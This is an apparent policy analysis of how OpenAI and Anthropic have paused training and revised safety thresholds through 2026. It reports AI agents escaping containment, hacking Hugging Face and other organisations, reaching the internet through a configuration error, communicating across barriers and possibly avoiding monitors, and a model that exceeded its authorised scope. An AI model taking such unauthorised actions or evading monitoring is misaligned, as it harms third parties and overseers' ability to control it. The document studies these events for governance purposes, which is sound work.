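The July breach happened during a test in which OpenAI's agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

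OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a limited, safer way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still paused on 1 September. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though smaller-scale training continued.

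Anthropic had also paused, but the public learned of it later. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It did so because of two incidents that had come to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations.

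Two weeks before Nolan's report, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause lasted several weeks, so it may well have been under way at the time. A developer can evidently stop training without outsiders noticing, so counts of public pauses may miss some of the delays developers face. Those counts also depend on what companies find useful to disclose.

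OpenAI's second containment failure came on 20 September. A research model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had ended that pause and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models both restarted that day.

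Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their enclosures, and they succeeded. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially use without its monitors detecting them.

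OpenAI itself decided that training was safe to resume, with only partial reassurance from outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

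These pauses show that both companies can stop valuable work at short notice. They are weaker evidence that thresholds bind, because an escape prompted each pause, and even a company without thresholds would have had good reason to stop. Another breach could harm strangers and bring lawsuits. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

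A supporter of the risk-limit reading could answer that a breach is new information about residual risk. If a company operates near its limit and learns that its containment is worse than it thought, it has to stop until the risk comes down. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this explanation, but also with a company protecting itself from liability, and the length of the pauses does not help to distinguish the two.

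### GPT-6.1 Astra and the move to staged reviews

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. Reuters (2026) added that the company had planned a public release in October and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

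Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for this quality. It had built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Astra's successor apparently fell short of a standard that OpenAI believed Astra had met.

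GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model. OpenAI expected to release it within weeks but withheld it because of safety results. No published capability threshold prompted that decision. The High and Critical thresholds describe how dangerous a model could be, while Astra failed on how well it kept to its instructions.

The financial sacrifice is hard to judge. OpenAI went without an upgrade but could still sell the original Astra, its main product. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a defective product, and many businesses would refuse to give it access to their systems. Ordinary commercial caution might have led to the same decision, although companies sometimes ship defective software on schedule.

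OpenAI was meanwhile turning such decisions into a procedure. On the day of the halt, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that an aspiration.

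Its November account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides the work into three stages:

- during research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments;
- when staff begin to use a model internally, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely;
- when customers get access, it protects against both misuse and misalignment at scale.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarised OpenAI's protections. Training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet. Once employees use a model, it can reach the wider web, company chat and internal code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring. A "Control Room" system can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI acknowledged that asking for more evidence throughout training slows its releases.

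Short delays to every model would be better evidence of commitment than a single pause, but they would be harder to see, because companies don't announce the loss of a few days at each stage and there is no noticeable restart. Outside assessors might help detect them. According to ITPro, OpenAI has given four organisations access to its internal systems, and METR is to examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

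Others doubt that safety cases will stop anything. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and he expects companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He is criticising a scheme in which outside auditors can halt development. If he is right, a company that judges its own safety cases offers even less assurance.

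### Anthropic's six weeks

No published threshold triggered Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had moved its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to improve both. He denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

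Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that, along with the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees off teams that advance capabilities, while still selling its current models. Business Standard reported that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

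All the accounts report the delay to pretraining, but they differ on whether Anthropic also held back finished models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* states that the company paused general release of new advanced models and quotes Amodei on "costly delays", but adds that the company had continued to release models in recent months.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Taking "a few months" as 90 days gives a rough scale:

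| Interruption | Days | Share of a 90-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 | 12% |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | 14 | 16% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 42 | 47% |

These shares are upper limits on the ground lost, provided that the delays do not overrun, because they assume that a company makes no progress while it waits and that its rivals never pause. Anthropic's researchers kept working, and a team that starts pretraining late may recover some of the time by using better methods. However, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six lost weeks would mean as much lost progress as twelve did a year before.

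Investors did not appear alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, a gain of roughly $200 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it is hard to argue that they reacted badly to it.

Of the six interruptions, this one fits the rule-only reading worst, because no test result or written trigger appears to have required it. It fits a risk limit fairly well, since a developer that thought its next model was more dangerous and its protections were unchanged would want to improve them first. But Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide whether it has been met. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. An extension would be more informative than the original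 six weeks, because it would mean Anthropic had put the standard ahead of a date it had already given its shareholders.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi was unconvinced by Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or commercial lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice because of outside forces.

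### Who else gains from a delay

By September, experts, analysts and former government evaluators were telling the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be sounding cautious to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk drew attention away from current harms, such as the military use of AI.

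OpenAI's spokesperson replied by pointing to the company's recent pause in training. The reply is fair, but it also shows how quickly a company can start to advertise a pause. OpenAI had told a journalist first that it was slowing Astra's release, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The pauses have also been useful in lobbying. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability limits. Anews reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would keep a cautious company from losing ground. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

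OpenAI lost 11 days of training, even if its motives were mixed and it later wrote about the loss in an essay. A company that wanted only publicity could have found an easier way to get it. But a developer arguing for common rules benefits if its own restraint looks like a sacrifice, so its claims of competitive harm deserve some skepticism. OpenAI said it had suffered such harm but didn't say which customers or how much revenue it had lost. The summer pauses may also have done less competitive harm than they seem to have, because if OpenAI's and Anthropic's overlapped, neither company gained much on the other.

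Security improvements also benefit Anthropic itself. It wants to protect its weights from theft partly because a thief could misuse them and partly because they are its most valuable property, so even a shareholder with no interest in catastrophic risk might approve six weeks of work to protect them.

Karnofsky had doubted that a policy like the RSP would make any frontier company pause or slow down much. Companies have since paused on their own, which he might not have expected, but mostly for reasons outside their published thresholds. The exception is Astra, whose release was delayed by less than four weeks after a breach that would have slowed OpenAI anyway. His prediction has held so far, though the Astra delay counts somewhat against it.

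## Have the thresholds stayed in place as models approached them?

Anthropic revised the RSP eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes itself as "a living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for the RSP. Rules for a new technology ought to change as people learn from using them. But a threshold cannot bind a company that moves it whenever a model gets close, so the direction and timing of each change matter.

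| Date | Policy | Main change | Direction | How close a model was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Duty to show that a model is far from a threshold replaces fixed tests; an autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | Both | All models still at ASL-2 |
| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance; adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Both | Opus 4 about seven weeks from release |
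| 15 April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Drops persuasion; sets stronger requirements for safeguards | Both | o3 one day from release |
| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security requirement | Looser | Opus 4 eight days from release |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Drops the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards; adds regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure | AI-research threshold already hard to rule out |
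| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | Defines what doubling the pace of AI progress means | Clarified, by choosing the harder reading to meet | Progress faster since October 2025 |
| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Tighter | Not tied to a threshold |
| 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear | Mythos 5 system card two weeks away |
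| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Narrows the AI-research threshold | Looser | Models possibly across it a week later |
| 18 August 2026 | Preparedness Framework, rewrite announced | Contents unknown | Unknown | OpenAI unable to rule out Critical for Astra |

Developers now release models so often that almost any threshold revision will fall shortly before a release, so a suspicious date is weak evidence that a developer moved a threshold to suit its next model. The stated reasons for each change, and what the change would have required of the next model, are better evidence.

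### The promise to define ASL-4

In its first RSP, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which Obsolete quoted on the day Opus 4 came out. Anthropic promised to settle the capability thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show whether a model was approaching those thresholds, before it trained an ASL-3 model. The company would then know how to recognise each level of danger before its models reached the level below.

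When Obsolete asked why Opus 4 had launched without a public definition of ASL-4, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had also tested Opus 4 against the next weapons threshold before release. But the policy did not contain the detailed warning-sign tests, and it left the ASL-4 protections to be specified in a future update.

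The October 2024 revision narrowed the term ASL, which had covered both models and safeguards, to mean only a set of safeguards. But Anthropic's changelog lists the decision "not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" under version 2.1, of 31 March 2025. By then, Anthropic had already written in the Sonnet 3.7 system card that its next model would quite possibly need ASL-3 safeguards. The company therefore dropped the commitment just before it was likely to have to fulfil it. Anthropic's web page summarising each revision lists the replacement commitment but not the one it dropped (Anthropic, 2026).

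Anthropic's reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to a dangerous level of skill in AI research and far from one in biology, so writing rules for both at once would make little sense. The company instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a weaker duty, because a company can reconsider a list and leave it unchanged. Anthropic could have kept the old promise separately for each threshold. It never added a detailed ASL-4 standard to the policy, and in 2026 it stopped writing lists of controls for future levels, which it had come to find "overly rigid".

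The October 2024 revision, version 2.0, also created the rule that led Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. The first RSP relied on predefined tests. Version 2.0 replaced them with the requirement to make an affirmative case, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be more cautious than necessary. Under the first RSP, results as mixed as Opus 4's might not have led to new safeguards.

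Other parts of version 2.0 were looser. Under the earlier policy, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have required ASL-3. Version 2.0 required only more testing and faster preparation for such a model, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability did not warrant ASL-3 at the level first considered. Anthropic also disclosed that it had broken the earlier policy by finishing one round of tests three days late and by not designing the tests in one field around the prescribed sixfold safety margin. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six and removed the fixed margin.

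These breaches were small, and Anthropic had practical reasons for changing the rule, though changing a rule after breaking it looks bad. It explained that testing every three months had pushed its teams to run evaluations often instead of improving them, and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the margin should be. This case is the strongest support for the developers' argument that they must revise rules as they learn from using them. It offers less support for the March 2025 change, because Anthropic dropped that promise without ever having tried to keep it through a change of level.

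### The security requirement before Opus 4's launch

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the ASL-3 Standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic could then meet the standard even if it couldn't stop a skilled employee from stealing the model's weights.

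The company argued that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to allow than a theft of the weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so the company thought they did not add significantly to the risk. For AI research, it worried mainly about a model sabotaging work from the inside, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

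The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because having few employees who could steal the weights makes a theft less likely but does not limit the damage from one. A single thief who published the weights would give an unguarded model to everyone with enough computing power to run it, and Anthropic could not patch the leak as it could a jailbreak. Anthropic may still have been right that jailbreaks were the larger risk in May 2025.

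This is the clearest case of a requirement that became easier just before it applied. The changelog does not show whether Anthropic could have met the earlier wording in time. If it could not, the revision prevented a delay. Otherwise, the company would have lost little by waiting, and it is hard to explain why it made the change that week. The revision did not weaken the classifiers, which Anthropic regarded as the main defence.

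By 2026 Anthropic was recommending stricter protection against insiders, at a higher threshold. It says that once AI can automate research, developers should ensure that even malicious employees with the highest access get no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't.

### When testing could no longer settle the matter

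The October 2024 policy added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 split it in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

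On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic kept its negative finding, even though this kind of difficulty had been enough to trigger the protections for Opus 4 in biology.

Anthropic still took much of the precaution that would have been required if it had found that Claude Opus 4.6 crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 along with its determination. The report served much the same purpose as the case required at AI R&D-4. This looks like a precautionary activation, though Anthropic didn't call it one, and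 an undemanding one, since it mainly required analysis.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. The current version has no threshold for automating entry-level research, the one that had become hard to rule out. Instead, it has a category for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results later. Anthropic plans to describe these systems' capabilities and its monitoring of them in its risk reports, so the work attached to the old threshold largely continued.

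### What version 3 replaced

Before 2026, the RSP was, in Anthropic's words, "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, effective 24 February 2026, ended that commitment.

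For each threshold, the new policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations by itself. Those recommendations now call for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of listing the safeguards it needs. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument.

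Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on without them, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". That counts slightly in its favour, because it was not changing the rule to release a model that the old one had already blocked. But Karnofsky considered the goals for the later thresholds nowhere near achievable, so Anthropic was on course to have to either stop or break the old rule.

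Some duties to delay survive. They apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and only in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
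- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

These two cases leave a wide gap. If one close rival has weak protections, neither case applies and Anthropic has no duty to wait. That situation prompted the rewrite. The first case may also be rare, since Amodei says American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic noted that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but it could do that without a policy.

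The rewrite made other requirements stricter. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering the risks that remain after its safeguards are in place. If a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, at least one outside organisation without a financial interest in the company must review the full text. Anthropic also promised to "strive to avoid" weakening a safety goal merely because it had failed to meet it. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented all this as a way to reinforce what had worked and fix what had not.

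The protections that Opus 4 received have stayed in place. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, and to maintain or improve the rest of the ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. The current threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons, while the 2025 version also covered radiological and nuclear ones.

Anthropic made its firm commitment where it already knew it could comply. If the thresholds limited risk, we would expect the firmest commitments at the thresholds where the danger is greatest. The company would answer that promising the impossible helps nobody, and that pausing would not lower the total risk if others used the time to overtake it. That is a serious policy argument, but by making it the company would concede that the old thresholds would not have stopped it for long.

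### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic now calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons made by people with basic technical training. It succeeds the threshold that led to Opus 4's protections. CB-2 covers novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's.

Anthropic wrote in its 9 June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

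The two findings are compatible because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. Under the wording adopted two weeks earlier, a model reaches CB-2 only if it can substitute for the scarce expertise now needed to create a new weapon. It must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes to design, test and release the weapon without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists the team would have needed with only the AI models of 2023. A model could save such a team months of work and still not replace the specialist.

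Anthropic said it revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern", but it did not say in the changelog whether the revision raised the threshold. The threshold is certainly higher than it was in 2025, when version 2.1 set it at capabilities that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 is much like that description, although "well-resourced threat actors" need not be states. Under the 2025 wording, the company would have struggled to make an affirmative case that Mythos 5 was far below the threshold.

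A good argument for the newer wording is that almost any excellent research tool gives a competent laboratory some uplift, so a threshold based on uplift alone might catch models that add little danger. The scarcity of expertise is a more specific obstacle, and removing it would matter more. But substitution is a demanding standard of proof. A developer that waits until a model can replace a specialist from start to finish accepts all the help that weaker models give before then.

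If a model had crossed CB-2, Anthropic would have had to do less than under its 2025 policy, which was expected to demand the full ASL-4 protections. Its present plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. Anthropic includes the much harder task of protecting model weights to roughly SL4, a RAND security level meant to withstand most state hackers, only in its recommendations for the whole industry. It therefore had less reason to avoid declaring the threshold crossed, which makes its negative finding somewhat easier to believe.

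### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve the automation of research. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" double the earlier rate of progress.

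Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years of progress in one. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms together make AI development 9 times more effective in an ordinary year. At double the rate, it would become 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective in a year. More generally, if *g* is the ordinary yearly multiple and *k* is the acceleration, the accelerated yearly multiple is *g^k*, and the threshold is *k* = 2.

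Anthropic took several attempts to word this. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified progress, which is the harder standard to meet because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. On its website, the company described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

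Anthropic narrowed the threshold further in version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, by excluding cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same because other sources of progress slow down. The exclusion fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The company admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". Even if the reason was sincere, the company made the revision when its models were near the threshold.

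Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on the changes to this threshold and the one for novel weapons. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with a bot, quotes the report's conclusion that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR's evaluators, who saw an unredacted copy, thought the public version understated the figure, which they calculated as 1.97 from the private numbers. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.

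METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, disagreed. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from the published evidence and the RSP's wording that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November.

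METR's figures explain the disagreement. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In an informal Slack poll by METR, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as without AI. If the threshold had depended on staff estimates of productivity, Anthropic would have passed it long before.

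Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Even with full access, researchers at METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

In a share prospectus on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it wrote in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner quotes both prospectuses, and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind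 inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that draws on Gizmodo, confirms their sequence.

In one sense this was more precautionary than the decision on Opus 4, because Anthropic acted before it had the models in question. Benchmarks measure progress after researchers have made it, so a company that waits for a clear trend could notice a dangerous acceleration too late. But Anthropic made the declaration nine days before its shares began trading, in a document where a misleading omission can bring lawsuits. The filings do not identify the future models or give the expected speed-up.

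Declaring the threshold met imposed few new requirements on Anthropic, which had begun preparing beforehand, as it had with Opus 4. Its plan for this level includes ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and an internal system that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. The plan also includes an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for threats from staff or models. Anthropic had launched the security research by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had met the jailbreak goal for biological and chemical weapons on 6 October, nearly three months early.

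Under the 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration would have required Anthropic to pause if it could not provide at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to keep weights from state-level thieves. Anthropic had removed that obligation by the time it crossed the threshold. It announced a six-week training delay 20 days later. The delay may well be connected with the same worries, but the company presented it as a decision to seek a higher standard.

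The company may have been more honest in its declaration because less was at stake. When crossing a threshold requires only reporting and further work, a company faces less of the pressure that Karnofsky described and can more easily admit to crossing it. The admission is therefore evidence that the company is candid about capability, but much weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice.

### Who approves a change

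Under Version 3.4, Anthropic's board still consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it approves a change, a procedure Anthropic cites when critics complain about shifting rules. Obsolete questioned how strong a check the Trust was. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but six months after that date the company's website listed only four directors in total.

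The Trust has since gained some power. It can require outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. But the Trust still has only a consultative role when Anthropic changes the policy itself, so if it refused to approve a risky decision under the existing rules, it could not stop the board from rewriting them.

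Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must see a fully unredacted risk report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Two hundred is still a large group, and the company protects staff who report violations, so employees would probably notice an unjustified change.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI rewrote its framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3 and three months before it first treated a model as High in biology. The company promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI would now track a capability only if it met five criteria. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement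 qualified. OpenAI put dangers it understood less well, such as models that replicate themselves or hide their abilities, into a separate group for research.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI held that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other parts of its safety work dealt with it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced. He pointed out that the first framework had reserved its Critical level for a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests, and he thought OpenAI still had to prepare its own response even if society needed to respond too.

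OpenAI's rewrite loosened the framework by removing an entire threshold. But OpenAI kept the biological threshold and applied it to ChatGPT agent in July, so the rewrite did not help the company avoid its first burdensome rating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and the Critical level extremely high, and says it is unclear how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

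A very high threshold is convenient for a developer if models never reach it. Astra reached the Critical threshold in under 17 months, and OpenAI rated the model Critical under its April 2025 framework. In the weeks between its first doubts and that rating, the company did not raise the threshold or reinterpret it to exclude Astra.

By 18 August, OpenAI had announced that it was revising the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could have tried to avoid the threshold by finishing the revision first and judging Astra by the new rules, but it used the old ones.

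However, the 2025 framework left one large gap by requiring safeguards for a Critical model without specifying them. OpenAI was to do that when the time came, much as Anthropic had left the contents of ASL-4 to a later update. So the threshold stayed in place while OpenAI decided what safeguards a model that crossed it would need. The new requirements were burdensome enough to interrupt work on Astra, but there is no earlier standard to compare them with.

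OpenAI used the Critical level again on 5 November for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company had used the model to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, including 588 previously unreported flaws. OpenAI gave the model to a few vetted customers and planned to extend access to everyone approved for its most advanced security programme. A Critical rating therefore restricts who may use a model without preventing its sale, and it is also good advertising for a product aimed at security researchers.

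OpenAI appears not to have published a successor to the April 2025 Preparedness Framework by December 2026. In May it added a document on legal compliance, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Its practice now goes beyond the Preparedness Framework, because the staged reviews and offline training it described in November do not depend on a High or Critical rating. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders cannot know whether these steps will become commitments or remain optional. Anthropic's latest policy in early November was still version 3.4, though the company was already considering another revision.

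### Doubt at the higher thresholds

Anthropic treated doubt more strictly at the lower biological threshold than at the higher one. The 2025 policy applied the burden of proof that led to Opus 4's safeguards to every capability threshold, but version 3.4 has no equivalent default. Anthropic now commits to discussing whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, so it can conclude on the balance of evidence that it has not.

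METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which implies a standard error of about 0.16 on a logarithmic scale. Assuming roughly normal errors on that scale, the probability that the pace had at least doubled is about 37% if the distribution is centred on 1.9, and 56% if it is centred on the middle of the interval. With these numbers, a developer could not show that it was unlikely to have crossed the line, but if it only had to say what it believed, it could reasonably answer either way. The other parts of Anthropic's definition involve more judgement than the pace of progress does.

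The wording is still partly precautionary. Anthropic need only find it plausible that automation caused the acceleration, and it may act on what it expects without waiting for proof. It did so in November, after making the consequences manageable.

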